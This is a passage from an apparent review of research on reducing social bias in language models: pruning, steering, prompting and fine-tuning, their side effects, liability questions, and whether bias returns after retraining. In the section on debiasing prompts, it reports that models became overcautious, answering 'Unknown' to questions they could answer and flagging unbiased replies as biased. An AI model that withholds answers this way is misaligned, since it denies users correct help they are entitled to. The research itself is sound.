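Pruning neurons selected for a specific prompt almost eliminated the gap, but Ma and colleagues tested the pruned model on the same prompt they had used to select the neurons. They describe this approach as a best case that may overfit. They also chose the 40% and 35% cut-offs after comparing results from dozens of combinations.

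The within-context cut is more impressive. Neurons found with nine other products removed about two-thirds of the gap on the tenth, so at least some of the effect isn't tied to a single product. The cross-context cut removed 37% of the gap. (The paper's introduction describes this as using financial decisions to reduce bias in commercial transactions, but the neurons came from all three of the other settings together.)

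Removing heads reduced bias less than removing neurons in every test, and had almost no effect when carried over to another setting. This is evidence against choosing heads by how strongly they attend to a name. It is little evidence about FASP or Attention Pruning, which choose heads by the effect of removing them.

The study has no matched random control. Each prompt-specific cut removes at least 5% of the neurons, so it would be useful to know how much removing a random 5% from the same layers would reduce the gap.

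The researchers measured usefulness only by the inlier ratio, the share of answers that contain a number within the range of the original model's answers. It was at least 0.98 after every cut, so the pruned models still gave plausible prices. However, the appendix suggests that a single range covers all the products, in which case an offer suitable for a car would also count as plausible for a chair. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model could still do other tasks, such as arithmetic or writing a letter.

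### A different bias or a smaller cut?

Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is at least partly specific to its context, and that no general "bias neuron" drives it in every context. But the three prunings also differ in size, because the prompt-specific one removes every neuron on one list, while the other two remove only neurons that appear on nine lists at once. If each neuron on the first list had an independent 50% chance of being on each of the other eight, only about one in 256 would appear on all nine.

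The researchers say the cross-context cut has the best inlier ratio because it changes the fewest components. They don't consider that this could also explain why it reduces bias the least. Cutting a neuron might reduce bias in every setting, but the neuron would still be left out if it narrowly missed one of the nine lists.

They could have separated the two explanations with the lists they already had. For example, they could have zeroed the full list from the pottery prompt and tested the model on the bicycle prompt. If a cut of about the same size as the prompt-specific one closed much less of the gap, that would be good evidence that the neurons differ between settings.

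The overlap between lists avoids the problem of cut size and gives their conclusion some support. The list for a given product included 12% to 16% of the neurons on a list from another setting, and products shared more with each other. But two random lists that each contain 5% of the neurons would share 5% of their entries on average, so the overlap between settings is at most about three times chance, and less if the lists are longer.

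Some of the low overlap could come from the selection rule. A neuron like B is on the list only because it falls in a narrow band of the rankings, and a slightly different prompt could push it out. Such neurons would make the lists look specific to their settings even if the neurons that produce bias were the same in every setting.

Another possible explanation for the pattern of overlap is that the shared neurons have more to do with prices than with race. Prompts about products shared the most neurons with those about services and the fewest with those about activities. Prompts about products and services both ask for a sum in dollars, while those about activities ask for hours.

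Bias can depend on the setting even if the model represents race in the same way everywhere. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, adding details about a company brought racial gaps back, but steering with directions taken from separate, artificial prompts reduced them in every setting. The model might recognise race from a name in much the same way each time, then use that information differently when it suggests a price or judges a CV. If so, removing the signal for race could reduce bias in many settings, but removing the neurons that turn it into a lower price would reduce bias only in prices.

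### Who should be responsible?

Ma and colleagues conclude from their results that the law should place responsibility on deployers, the companies that put a model to a particular use. If a few neurons caused bias everywhere, a model's developer could remove them once for everyone who used it. But if bias depends on the setting, the developer can't anticipate every use, and may not have the private data needed to test for it.

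The paper says that liability for deployers "may be a necessary component" of a broader approach, but it doesn't say that developers should have no responsibility. Co-author Julian Nyarko says in Stanford Law School's announcement, *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable*, that there are good reasons to hold developers accountable for some of the harm. The announcement suggests that regulators could require deployers to audit their systems for bias and be open about how they use AI. It also lists hiring decisions among the settings in the study, but none of the paper's prompts is about hiring.

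Much of the argument doesn't depend on the neuron findings. A company that screens job applicants knows what decisions it is using the model for and can test the model on realistic applications, which the developer usually can't do. But a deployer that rents a model would need the developer's help to use the study's method.

If general pruning removes 37% of a racial gap, still leaves plausible answers and doesn't harm the model in other ways, a developer would have good reason to use it. Even if it fails, prompting, fine-tuning or steering might still work.

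### The AI Act and the Workday case

The paper cites the EU's AI Act as a model because the Act places extra duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring and medical devices. The paper calls the Act "proposed", although the EU had published the final law seven months earlier, in July 2024.

Those duties still don't apply. The EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

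The Act also divides responsibility differently from the paper. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model and sells it is normally the "provider" of a high-risk system and has most of the high-risk duties. The employer that uses the tool is the "deployer". This fits the paper's argument that duties should follow the use, but the company with the most duties is often neither the model's developer nor the employer.

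The paper's other example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, the court refused to dismiss the whole case because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as its customers' agent, according to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Ma and colleagues describe the ruling too broadly when they write that the court agreed that such a company should be liable like an employer.

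The paper also makes the ruling sound firmer by leaving out the word "potentially". Another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, quotes the court as writing that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", but the paper starts its quotation at "gut".

The case is continuing, and the court has not decided whether Workday discriminated. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss new claims, including one that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications.

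According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 not to let applicants sue as nationwide classes, and to break up an age-discrimination group that more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday makes an argument similar to the one in the pruning study. It says a court would have to examine its role job by job, because each customer switches on and configures the features and each employer decides whom to reject. Ma and colleagues are more interested in whether liability should extend to a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to a company like Workday, which the case doesn't address. They argue that extending liability would be less effective unless the developer could get data from the specific use.

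### Treating one bias and measuring four

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand and colleagues looked at a different kind of carry-over. They took ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried four treatments:

- Logit steering removes a bias direction from the activations at the second-to-last layer.
- Activation patching removes the same direction at each of the last five layers.
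- BiasEdit changes weights in the second-to-last layer.
- Prompting adds a request to avoid the targeted bias.

The researchers applied each treatment to every model four times, targeting gender, profession, race and religion bias in turn. Each time, they used StereoSet to measure all four kinds of bias. This gave 160 experiments and 640 results, 160 for the targeted bias and 480 for the others.

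The ICAT score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%) and got significantly worse for an untargeted bias in about 151 of 480 (31.5%). We can't conclude from these two figures alone that the treatments do more harm than good without knowing how often the targeted score got worse and how often an untargeted one improved.

A worse ICAT score also doesn't necessarily mean more bias, because the score also falls when language modelling gets worse. Suppose a treatment for gender bias leaves the stereotype score for race at 60 but lowers the language modelling score from 90 to 80. The ICAT score for race falls from 72 to 64, which could be counted as an increase in racial bias even though the model is no more stereotyped about race than before.

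The average changes look more like general damage than a trade of one bias for another. When the treatments targeted profession, the ICAT score for profession fell by 3.16 points on average. When they targeted race, the profession score fell by 3.20 and the race score by 1.70. Chand and colleagues describe both drops in the profession score as statistically significant, but they compared 16 combinations of targeted and measured bias, and neither drop would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

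A chart of stereotype scores alone gives some evidence of real trade-offs, with a dense cluster of experiments in which the targeted bias lessened and another got worse. The paper doesn't count these experiments, so the 31.5% is the closest available figure for how often treating one bias worsened another. That figure probably includes many cases where the treatment damaged the model's language ability.

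### Which treatments did the most harm?

In Chand and colleagues' experiments, BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the bias it targeted 72.5% of the time, compared with 45% for prompting, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. They don't count the side effects for each method, so the methods can't be directly ranked by side effects.

A treatment that moved the score at random would lower it about half the time, so three of the four did no better than chance. The count can also overstate success because it includes any fall in the stereotype score, even one from 52 to 40, which leaves the model further from the ideal of 50.

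BiasEdit was the most effective method, but its effects on the targeted bias varied far more than those of the other methods. It also produced the three largest improvements in untargeted biases, though in one of those cases the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. Logit steering seems to have failed mostly because it was too weak, though it may also have done some harm.

Some of the methods probably looked worse than they are because of how the researchers applied them. They calculated the steering directions from the final layer but removed them from earlier layers, where the model may not represent gender or race along the same direction. They also removed the whole signal, whereas Karvonen and Marks moved it to a midpoint.

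Prompting was also at a disadvantage because seven of the ten models were base models, which developers haven't trained to follow instructions. There is little reason to expect a request to treat all genders equally to work on a model like GPT-Neo-1.3B, so this result is weak evidence of how well prompting works on chatbots.

The researchers trained BiasEdit's editor on the same StereoSet examples that they used for the other methods, so its success on the targeted bias may come partly from training on the test items.

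The results also depend on which bias was measured. When treatments targeted other biases, religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion is closely tied to gender roles, ethnicity and jobs in the text that models learn from. But they also point out that StereoSet has few items on religion (78, compared with 976 on race). If a treatment changed the model's preference on ten religion items at random, the stereotype score for religion would typically move by about 4 points, compared with about 0.3 points for ten changes on race.

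Seven of the ten models lost some language modelling ability, and smaller models generally lost more. On average, Qwen2.5-3B became more stereotyped and less coherent. A side effect found in one model therefore may not appear in another.

### Why Attention Pruning found the opposite

When Dasu and colleagues pruned to reduce gender bias, scores for other kinds of bias fell. This seems to contradict *No Free Lunch*, but the two studies tested different treatments and used very different measures.

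The toxicity gaps in Attention Pruning can shrink just because a model writes more politely about everyone, but that doesn't necessarily improve its StereoSet bias score. A pruned model could easily have smaller toxicity gaps for every group and still assign the higher probability to the sentence in which a Hispanic neighbour doesn't speak English.

Random cuts also lowered the gender score in all six models, so they might lower the race and age scores too, without removing anything those biases share with gender bias.

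Damage to the model also affects the studies' scores differently. A loss of language ability lowers the ICAT score for every kind of bias, but it can improve the toxicity score. Attention Pruning raised perplexity in all six models, so a measure that combined fairness with language ability might have shown smaller gains, or losses for some kinds of bias.

Neither study shows how pruning for one bias affects stereotypes about other groups, because *No Free Lunch* didn't test pruning and Attention Pruning didn't test stereotypes. Pruning for one bias probably does affect others, since different kinds of bias shared many of their top neurons in the Llama models that Martra and colleagues studied. It could reduce those other biases or make them worse. Pruning aimed at age bias in Salamandra-2B and at gender bias in DistilGPT-2 left both models further from neutral on religion.

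## How much general ability does each approach cost?

A neuron pushes the model's representation in the same direction whenever it is active, whatever the sentence is about. One neuron might make "nurse", "ward" and "hospital" more likely, which helps the model complete a sentence about where an ambulance took someone but produces a stereotype in a sentence about a woman's job. If 1 request in 100 brings out the stereotype and 5 in 100 involve hospitals, zeroing the neuron removes the stereotype but makes the model slightly worse on five times as many requests.

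Fine-tuning could in principle change the weights so that the neuron stays active only in the ambulance sentence, but it may also change much else. Another option is to keep the neuron and reduce its activation only when the model is producing biased output.

### Masking neurons only when needed

*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* describes a method of this kind for conversations. It has four steps:

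1. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude rate how biased the model's reply is at turn t. Their weighted average is S_t, from 0 to 1.
2. Integrated Gradients traces that score back to individual MLP neurons, with separate scores for the current turn and for influence carried over from earlier turns.
3. A probe compares the activations of those neurons across turns. It produces a memory score, C_t, for how far the bias persists.
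4. As the model writes, it multiplies the activations of the selected neurons by a gate between 0 and 1. When the bias signals fade, the neurons return to normal.

The paper gives the gate as g = σ(S_t + 0.8 C_t), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As printed, this works backwards, because the gate rises from 0.5 with no bias to 0.86 when both scores are 1, so the neurons would be most active when the bias is worst. Using 1 − g instead would fix the direction but still halve the neurons' activity in a conversation with no bias. An appendix mentions thresholds below which the masking switches off, so the researchers probably ran something other than the printed formula.

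They tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek's 7B chat model. They also removed parts of it to see what each contributes, and tried zeroing the same neurons permanently. These are the quality scores, where higher is better:

| Version | Knowledge | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent zeroing | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| No tracing to neurons | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
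| No memory probe | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Full method | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

"Knowledge" is the share of replies in which the model hasn't lost information, and "faithfulness" is the share of its claims that are true. According to the paper, permanent zeroing gave the largest immediate reduction in bias but made replies shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even for neutral questions.

The damage from pruning is hard to judge because the table has no row for the untreated model. The researchers report elsewhere that the full method improved knowledge and faithfulness, so part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.93 is a gain from masking rather than a loss from pruning. The claim about bias also fits poorly with their main comparison, where permanent pruning lowered Mistral's share of biased replies from 44% to 33% and the full method lowered it to 23%, averaged over six kinds of conversation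 in FairMT-Bench. The word "immediate" in that claim may refer only to the first turns.

Conditional masking also adds running time, which the researchers put at 1.3 milliseconds per turn on top of about 28 for the model itself. This figure leaves out tracing the bias to neurons, which took about 700 milliseconds per five-turn conversation, or five times as long as running the model. The appendix is inconsistent about whether this tracing happens in advance or once per turn, and the method adds little running time only if it happens in advance.

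### Why other cuts looked almost free

Martra and colleagues reported that their pruned models kept 99.49% of their general performance, which is hard to reconcile with the vague, off-topic replies in the conversation study. One possible reason is that Martra and colleagues cut at most 20 neurons in their ability tests. In the conversation study, the effect on bias peaked at k = 25, but it isn't clear what k counts. The published algorithm picks the top k neurons in every layer, once for the current turn and once for earlier turns, which could mean up to 1,600 neurons in Mistral's 32 layers. The appendix describes a single ranking across all layers, which would mean 25 neurons. In that case, the two studies cut about the same number of neurons, and something else has to explain the difference.

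The measured loss of ability probably also depends on the type of test. A model still gets a multiple-choice question right if the cut weakens its preference for the correct option without reversing it. A written reply takes many steps, each of which depends on the ones before. If a cut gave the model a 0.1% chance of going off track at each token, it would get through a one-token answer 99.9% of the time but a 200-token reply only 82% of the time. This damage would hardly show up on a benchmark like MMLU but would be obvious to someone chatting with the model.

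### Comparing costs at the same reduction in bias

A treatment that barely changes a model usually reduces its general ability little, so comparing losses of ability is misleading without also comparing reductions in bias. In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) therefore compared prompted models with fine-tuned versions whose bias scores were within 0.005 of the prompted ones. They used eight small models with 61 to 256 million parameters and targeted gender bias. The prompts contained either a one-sentence instruction or a set of examples, and the fine-tuning used two methods from 2020 and 2021, one of which was counterfactual data augmentation.

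Fine-tuning reduced performance more than prompting did on reading comprehension, logical inference and working out whom a pronoun refers to. It also changed the models more. The researchers compared each model's final vector before and after treatment, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction. The scores averaged 0.51 to 0.66 with fine-tuning and 0.73 to 0.87 with prompting. The researchers conclude that changing the weights erases useful information, although a changed vector isn't necessarily worse.

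This result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were tiny and newer fine-tuning methods can do much less damage. In *I CAN Debias*, LoRA avoided most of the loss. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), the training method BiasUnlearn left performance close to that of the original models, while BiasEdit, the weight-editing method, significantly lowered every model's language modelling score. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested fine-tuning on two models and on LLaDA, which fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's bias fell with no significant loss in general knowledge or instruction following, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning also preserved its maths ability. For each of the other two models, at least one training method caused no significant loss on any test.

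*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and steering, though it does not cover social bias. It tests 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, and again for relevance, meaning how well it addressed the user's request. The table gives some of the results for the smaller model. The last column divides the loss of relevance by the gain in concept score, so lower is better.

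| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

The tailored prompt clearly reduced general ability the least per point of improvement, but the fixed template reduced it more than LoRA did, so the wording of a prompt matters a lot. On both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than the tailored prompt also caused more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew as the researchers increased the steering strength.

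The ranking may not hold for debiasing. Mentioning an unrelated concept makes an answer about car repairs less relevant, but a fairer answer doesn't need any extra material. Neither this study nor the one by Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin includes pruning, so we still don't know how much general ability a model loses when pruning reduces bias by the same amount as the other methods.

### What debiasing prompts cost

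A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it adds tokens to every request and often makes the response slower. Permanent pruning and fine-tuning require most of their work up front.

More seriously, the model may stop answering questions it could have answered. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of prompt on both halves of BBQ. "Unknown" is always wrong on the disambiguated half.

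| Model and prompt | Ambiguous, correct | Disambiguated, correct | Disambiguated, "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B, revision | 42.0% | 67.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B, short added phrase | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 85.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5, none | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, revision | 87.4% | 64.7% | 30.9% |
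| GPT-3.5, short added phrase | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |

With the short added phrase, Mistral answered "Unknown" more often, whether or not that was correct. Counting both halves equally, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 83.9% to 72.9%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy to 61.2% and GPT-3.5's slightly, to 84.7%.

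The BBQ bias score doesn't reflect any of this, because it doesn't penalise "Unknown" answers. Mistral's score on ambiguous questions fell from 3.00 to 0.15 with the added phrase, which looks nearly perfect.

The models may have been overcautious partly because they were poor at recognising bias. When Yang, Zhan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat whether answers were biased, it wrongly flagged over 90% of the unbiased ones. These models date from 2023, and more capable ones may do better, as Llama-3.3-70B did with the guided revision of Raj and colleagues.

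The same prompt can also affect general ability very differently from one model to another. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports how accurately three models identified the person a word in a sentence referred to, with and without a prompt designed to block the influence of stereotypes. Bias fell in all three. Accuracy rose slightly in two, from 98.0% to 98.3% and from 94.9% to 96.7%, but fell from 92.8% to 77.1% in the third.

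### Treating groups as the same when they differ

Most debiasing methods are designed to make a model respond to two groups in the same way. This is wrong when the groups really differ. For example, a model that assigns the same probability to "mom" and "dad" giving birth is less accurate and no fairer.

*Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this kind of over-correction. GPT-4 wrote statements about true differences between groups, such as that Christians celebrate the resurrection of Jesus at Easter, and human annotators checked them. The retention score is the percentage of these statements on which the treated model gives the same answer as the untreated one.

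Their own method, FAST, first finds the layer with the most influence on biased predictions, then adds a small network alongside that layer's MLP. Training changes only the added network and tries to make this total small:

loss = gap + 40 × drift on biased prompts + 0.1 × drift on group prompts.

The gap is the average difference between the probabilities of a stereotyped statement and its counterpart about another group. The other two terms measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original, first on the same prompts and then on simple openings such as "Mom is". The researchers trained BERT to reduce gender bias with and without these two terms:

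| Version | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Retention of true differences | Language modelling score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 60.3 | 100 | 84.2 |
| Gap only | 47.9 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Gap and drift on biased prompts | 51.8 | 92.9 | 86.9 |
| Full method | 51.2 | 95.8 | 86.3 |

Equalising the groups without any protection almost removed the preference for stereotypes, but it also changed nearly half of the model's answers about true differences. If the test is a choice between two words, random guessing would give about the same retention score of 52.4. The first protective term produced most of the recovery. The second added about three points, which may be noise. Most of the paper's gender retention scores are exact multiples of 1/48, so the test probably has only 48 statements, each worth about two points.

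The older methods in the comparison kept between 58% and 88% of the true gender differences. Two general-purpose weight editors, ROME and MEMIT, kept 97% and 94% but hardly changed the stereotype score, which stayed at about 60. Retention therefore needs to be compared between methods that reduce bias by similar amounts.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT directly with the full loss, which brought the stereotype score close to 50. Retention fell to 54.2 when they trained all the layers and 52.1 when they trained only one. This suggests that adding a small network is safer than changing the original weights. But FAST uses a learning rate of 0.1, thousands of times higher than usual for BERT, and if they fine-tuned at the same rate, that alone could explain the damage. FAST did less well on a larger model, Llama-2-7B, which kept 78.6% of the true differences and still had a stereotype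 score of 55.7.

The retention score measures agreement with the untreated model, not accuracy, so correcting a mistake would count as a loss. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) instead wrote questions with correct answers. One asks which group a synagogue may restrict its search to when hiring an executive director. US law allows it to restrict the search to Reform Jews, so a model that has learned never to consider religion in hiring will get this wrong.

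Their eight sets of questions each have 1,000 items where the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should be treated the same. A model's difference awareness is the share of the first kind that it answers correctly, and guessing would get a third of them right. A second score measures how well the model avoids drawing distinctions where it shouldn't. Half of the sets depend on value judgments, such as which stereotype would do more harm, so people may reasonably disagree with some of the answers.

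Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing debiasing methods, including prompts that instruct a model to correct itself, can make difference awareness worse. Over-correction is therefore a risk for prompting as well as training, and probably a particular risk for pruning methods that rank neurons by how strongly they respond to a group word. A neuron that helps the model tell Christians from Muslims would rank high, and the model needs that distinction to answer the question about Easter.

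Ordinary bias tests won't reveal that a treatment has wiped out a model's knowledge of group differences. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 reward a model for ignoring such differences, so the treatment could look like a complete success on them.

### Benchmarks that miss the loss

General ability tests can miss the damage from debiasing because few of their questions involve the words it affects. If debiasing lowers accuracy by 10 points on a tenth of the questions and doesn't change it on the rest, the overall score falls by only one point.

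Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, measured how debiasing affects scores on GLUE, a set of nine language tests that many debiasing papers used. In the largest test, which involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, 18% of the items contained a female word and 8% an occupation. The researchers applied three gender-debiasing methods to BERT and scored the items with female words separately. In all 27 comparisons, those items showed a larger loss or a smaller gain than the full test. With counterfactual data augmentation, the score on a grammar test fell by 1.4 points overall but by 3.4 on items with female words. In four comparisons, the score on the full test rose slightly while the score on items with female words fell.

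They also varied the amount of debiasing by swapping the gender in anywhere from none to all of the training sentences. On items with gendered words, the loss grew as they swapped more sentences. The full scores on two of the three largest tests fluctuated with no clear trend, so they were a poor indicator even of how much debiasing the model had received.

The true share of affected items may be even lower than the reported counts suggest. The search found male words in 269 of 277 items in one test and in all 71 in another, so many that it may have counted the "he" inside words like "the".

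Testing too few abilities causes a similar problem. The steering method A-PSR beats the tailored prompt on an older benchmark that measures only concept, relevance and fluency. That advantage disappeared when Yang, Jiang and colleagues used their full set of 15 measures, which also covers knowledge, maths, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and bias on BBQ. They also tested prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The smaller model usually expressed the concept about as well as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods reduced relevance more than they did in English. For the simple difference of averages, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

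### What a fair test of ability needs

A fair comparison starts with the untreated model and sets every treatment to reduce bias by about the same amount. Where that isn't possible, researchers can vary the strength of each treatment and plot the loss of general ability against the reduction in bias. For pruning, they should run the same ability tests on control models with randomly chosen neurons removed, to show whether choosing the neurons carefully avoids any damage.

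Tests of general ability should include many questions that mention the affected groups, scored separately from the rest. Some of these questions should have answers that depend on a true difference between groups, and others should give enough information that "Unknown" is wrong. A test is of little use if the untreated model already scores near chance on it.

Evaluators should also test written replies alongside multiple-choice questions, preferably over several turns and in every language the product supports. People should read some of these replies, including answers to neutral questions, because this is where permanent zeroing made the model vague and off-topic. Evaluators should also report the time and tokens per answer, since a prompt can double the cost of running the model without lowering any test score.

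## Does the effect last through further training, compression and long conversations?

Most tests have measured bias right after treatment. Companies often then train the model on their own documents, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and release it to users who ask questions the tests didn't cover. Any of these steps could bring the bias back.

### Models can relearn what pruning removed

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed half the neurons from three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and then trained the models again. The models had been fine-tuned to pick out names of people, places and organisations in news text, and the researchers targeted the neurons for place names rather than for bias.

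They ranked neurons by how much each neuron's average activation differed between words for places and other words. Like Martra and colleagues' BiasScore, this ranking doesn't measure any effect on the output. They set the top half to zero and retrained the models on the same task. These are the F1 scores, which combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right (1 is perfect). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

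| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After the cut | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs later | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs later | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its task performance after pruning, then regained most of it after two epochs of retraining. The DistilGPT2 result is harder to interpret, because removing random neurons did more damage than removing the selected ones. The selected half of DistilGPT2's neurons was apparently less important for the task.

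The concept returned after retraining, but in different layers. DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons most sensitive to place names before pruning and 9% after retraining, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%, and the layer before it gained the most. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers. (The paper lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover 12 layers, which matches the smallest version, with about 124 million.) Some of this shift comes from the procedure itself, because pruning removed the most sensitive neurons, which were concentrated in the last layers.

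Neurons that took over the concept often kept part of their old role, so pruning them too would remove more than the concept. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze" and "Administrative". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight, "Bronze" was back on the list next to "Malaysian".

The retraining data contained over 7,000 labelled place names, so it trained the models directly to relearn the concept. Training a bias-pruned model on product manuals would do much less to make it relearn stereotypes. No published study appears to have pruned a language model for bias, trained it further and measured the bias again. The bias might return quickly, since zeroing the top religion neuron in Llama-3.2-1B changed little even without retraining, which suggests that other neurons may already have a similar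 function.

### Whether a zeroed neuron can restart

Whether a neuron stays off through further training also depends on which of its weights were set to zero. In a gated MLP, a neuron's contribution is the product of three parts, one each from gate_i, up_i and down_i, so the gradient for each part includes the other two as factors. If only one of the three is zero, the other two are still active, so the first training step can give it a new value and turn the neuron back on. If all three are zero, every gradient is zero and ordinary training leaves the neuron off.

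Martra and colleagues zero all three sets of weights for each neuron they prune, so those neurons would stay off during further training, though the rest of the network could still take over their role. An attention head with only its value weights at zero could become active again. Deleting a component prevents it from restarting.

### Debiasing followed by fine-tuning

Researchers have more evidence on models that were debiased by training and then fine-tuned for a task, but two studies from 2022 reached conflicting conclusions.

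Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, reduced gender bias in seven BERT-type models using three methods: counterfactual data augmentation, extra dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and a method that removes gender information from the hidden layers. All three lowered bias on tests of sentence probabilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to guess occupations from biographies, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and rate how similar two sentences are. On the first two tasks, the debiased models generally ended up more biased than models that had never been debiased, but on the third they ended up less biased.

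Kaneko and colleagues also tracked two of the models over 5,500 training steps and saw bias rise on every task. Part of that rise is expected, because a classifier that has hardly learned a task treats everyone alike, so the comparison with untreated models is better evidence.

They attribute the increase in bias to the task data. All three datasets mention men more often than women, and ranking them by this imbalance gives the same order as ranking them by how many models became more biased. With three datasets, the rankings would match by chance one time in six. Ranking the datasets by size, from 5,700 examples to about 393,000, also gives the same order, so longer training could explain the result equally well.

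Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They debiased BERT and GPT-2 with data augmentation or dropout, then trained them to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset or to work with RtGender, a collection of online comments with gender labels. These are BERT's scores for gender on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal:

| Treatment | No later training | After Jigsaw | After RtGender |
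|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 51.9 | 56.1 |
| Data augmentation | 55.3 | 42.4 | 47.7 |
| Dropout | 55.7 | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Jeoung and Diesner count every lower score as better, so they conclude that debiasing survived. But 42.4 is further below 50 than the untreated model's 57.3 is above it. The initial debiasing effect was also small. The scores are all multiples of 1/262, which suggests a test with 262 sentence pairs. If so, the treatments had changed the result by a net four or five pairs.

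The other test, SEAT, gave quite different results. On one set of its sentences, BERT debiased with data augmentation became far more biased than untreated BERT after both were trained on RtGender. The debiased model's score went from 0.79 to 1.96, while the untreated model's went from 0.93 to −0.27.

Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the disagreement in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* by varying the later training data. They debiased BERT with data augmentation and fine-tuned it on three datasets, varying the share of sentences with female words from none to all and the number of examples from 100 to 10,000. The debiased model's StereoSet score rose to about 55 at most, and with few examples it stayed close to its starting value. They conclude that the debiased model's score is roughly the lowest that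 a fine-tuned version will reach, and that how far the fine-tuned version's score ends up above it depends on the fine-tuning data.

This fits the results of Kaneko and colleagues, who found that the least bias returned with the smallest dataset. But the lower limit has only been observed in these experiments and may not hold in general. Training on sentences that contradict stereotypes could presumably push a score below it, and the CrowS-Pairs scores in the table did fall below their starting points. The share of female words is a crude measure of bias, since a dataset could mention women in every sentence and stereotype them each time.

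Much of the conflict comes from measuring different things. Kaneko and colleagues compared how the finished classifiers treated men and women, while the other two studies mainly compared sentence probabilities. Kaneko and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two kinds of measure across 28 models, so the conflicting results can each be right for the test used. For someone who plans to use the classifier, how it treats men and women matters more than sentence probabilities.

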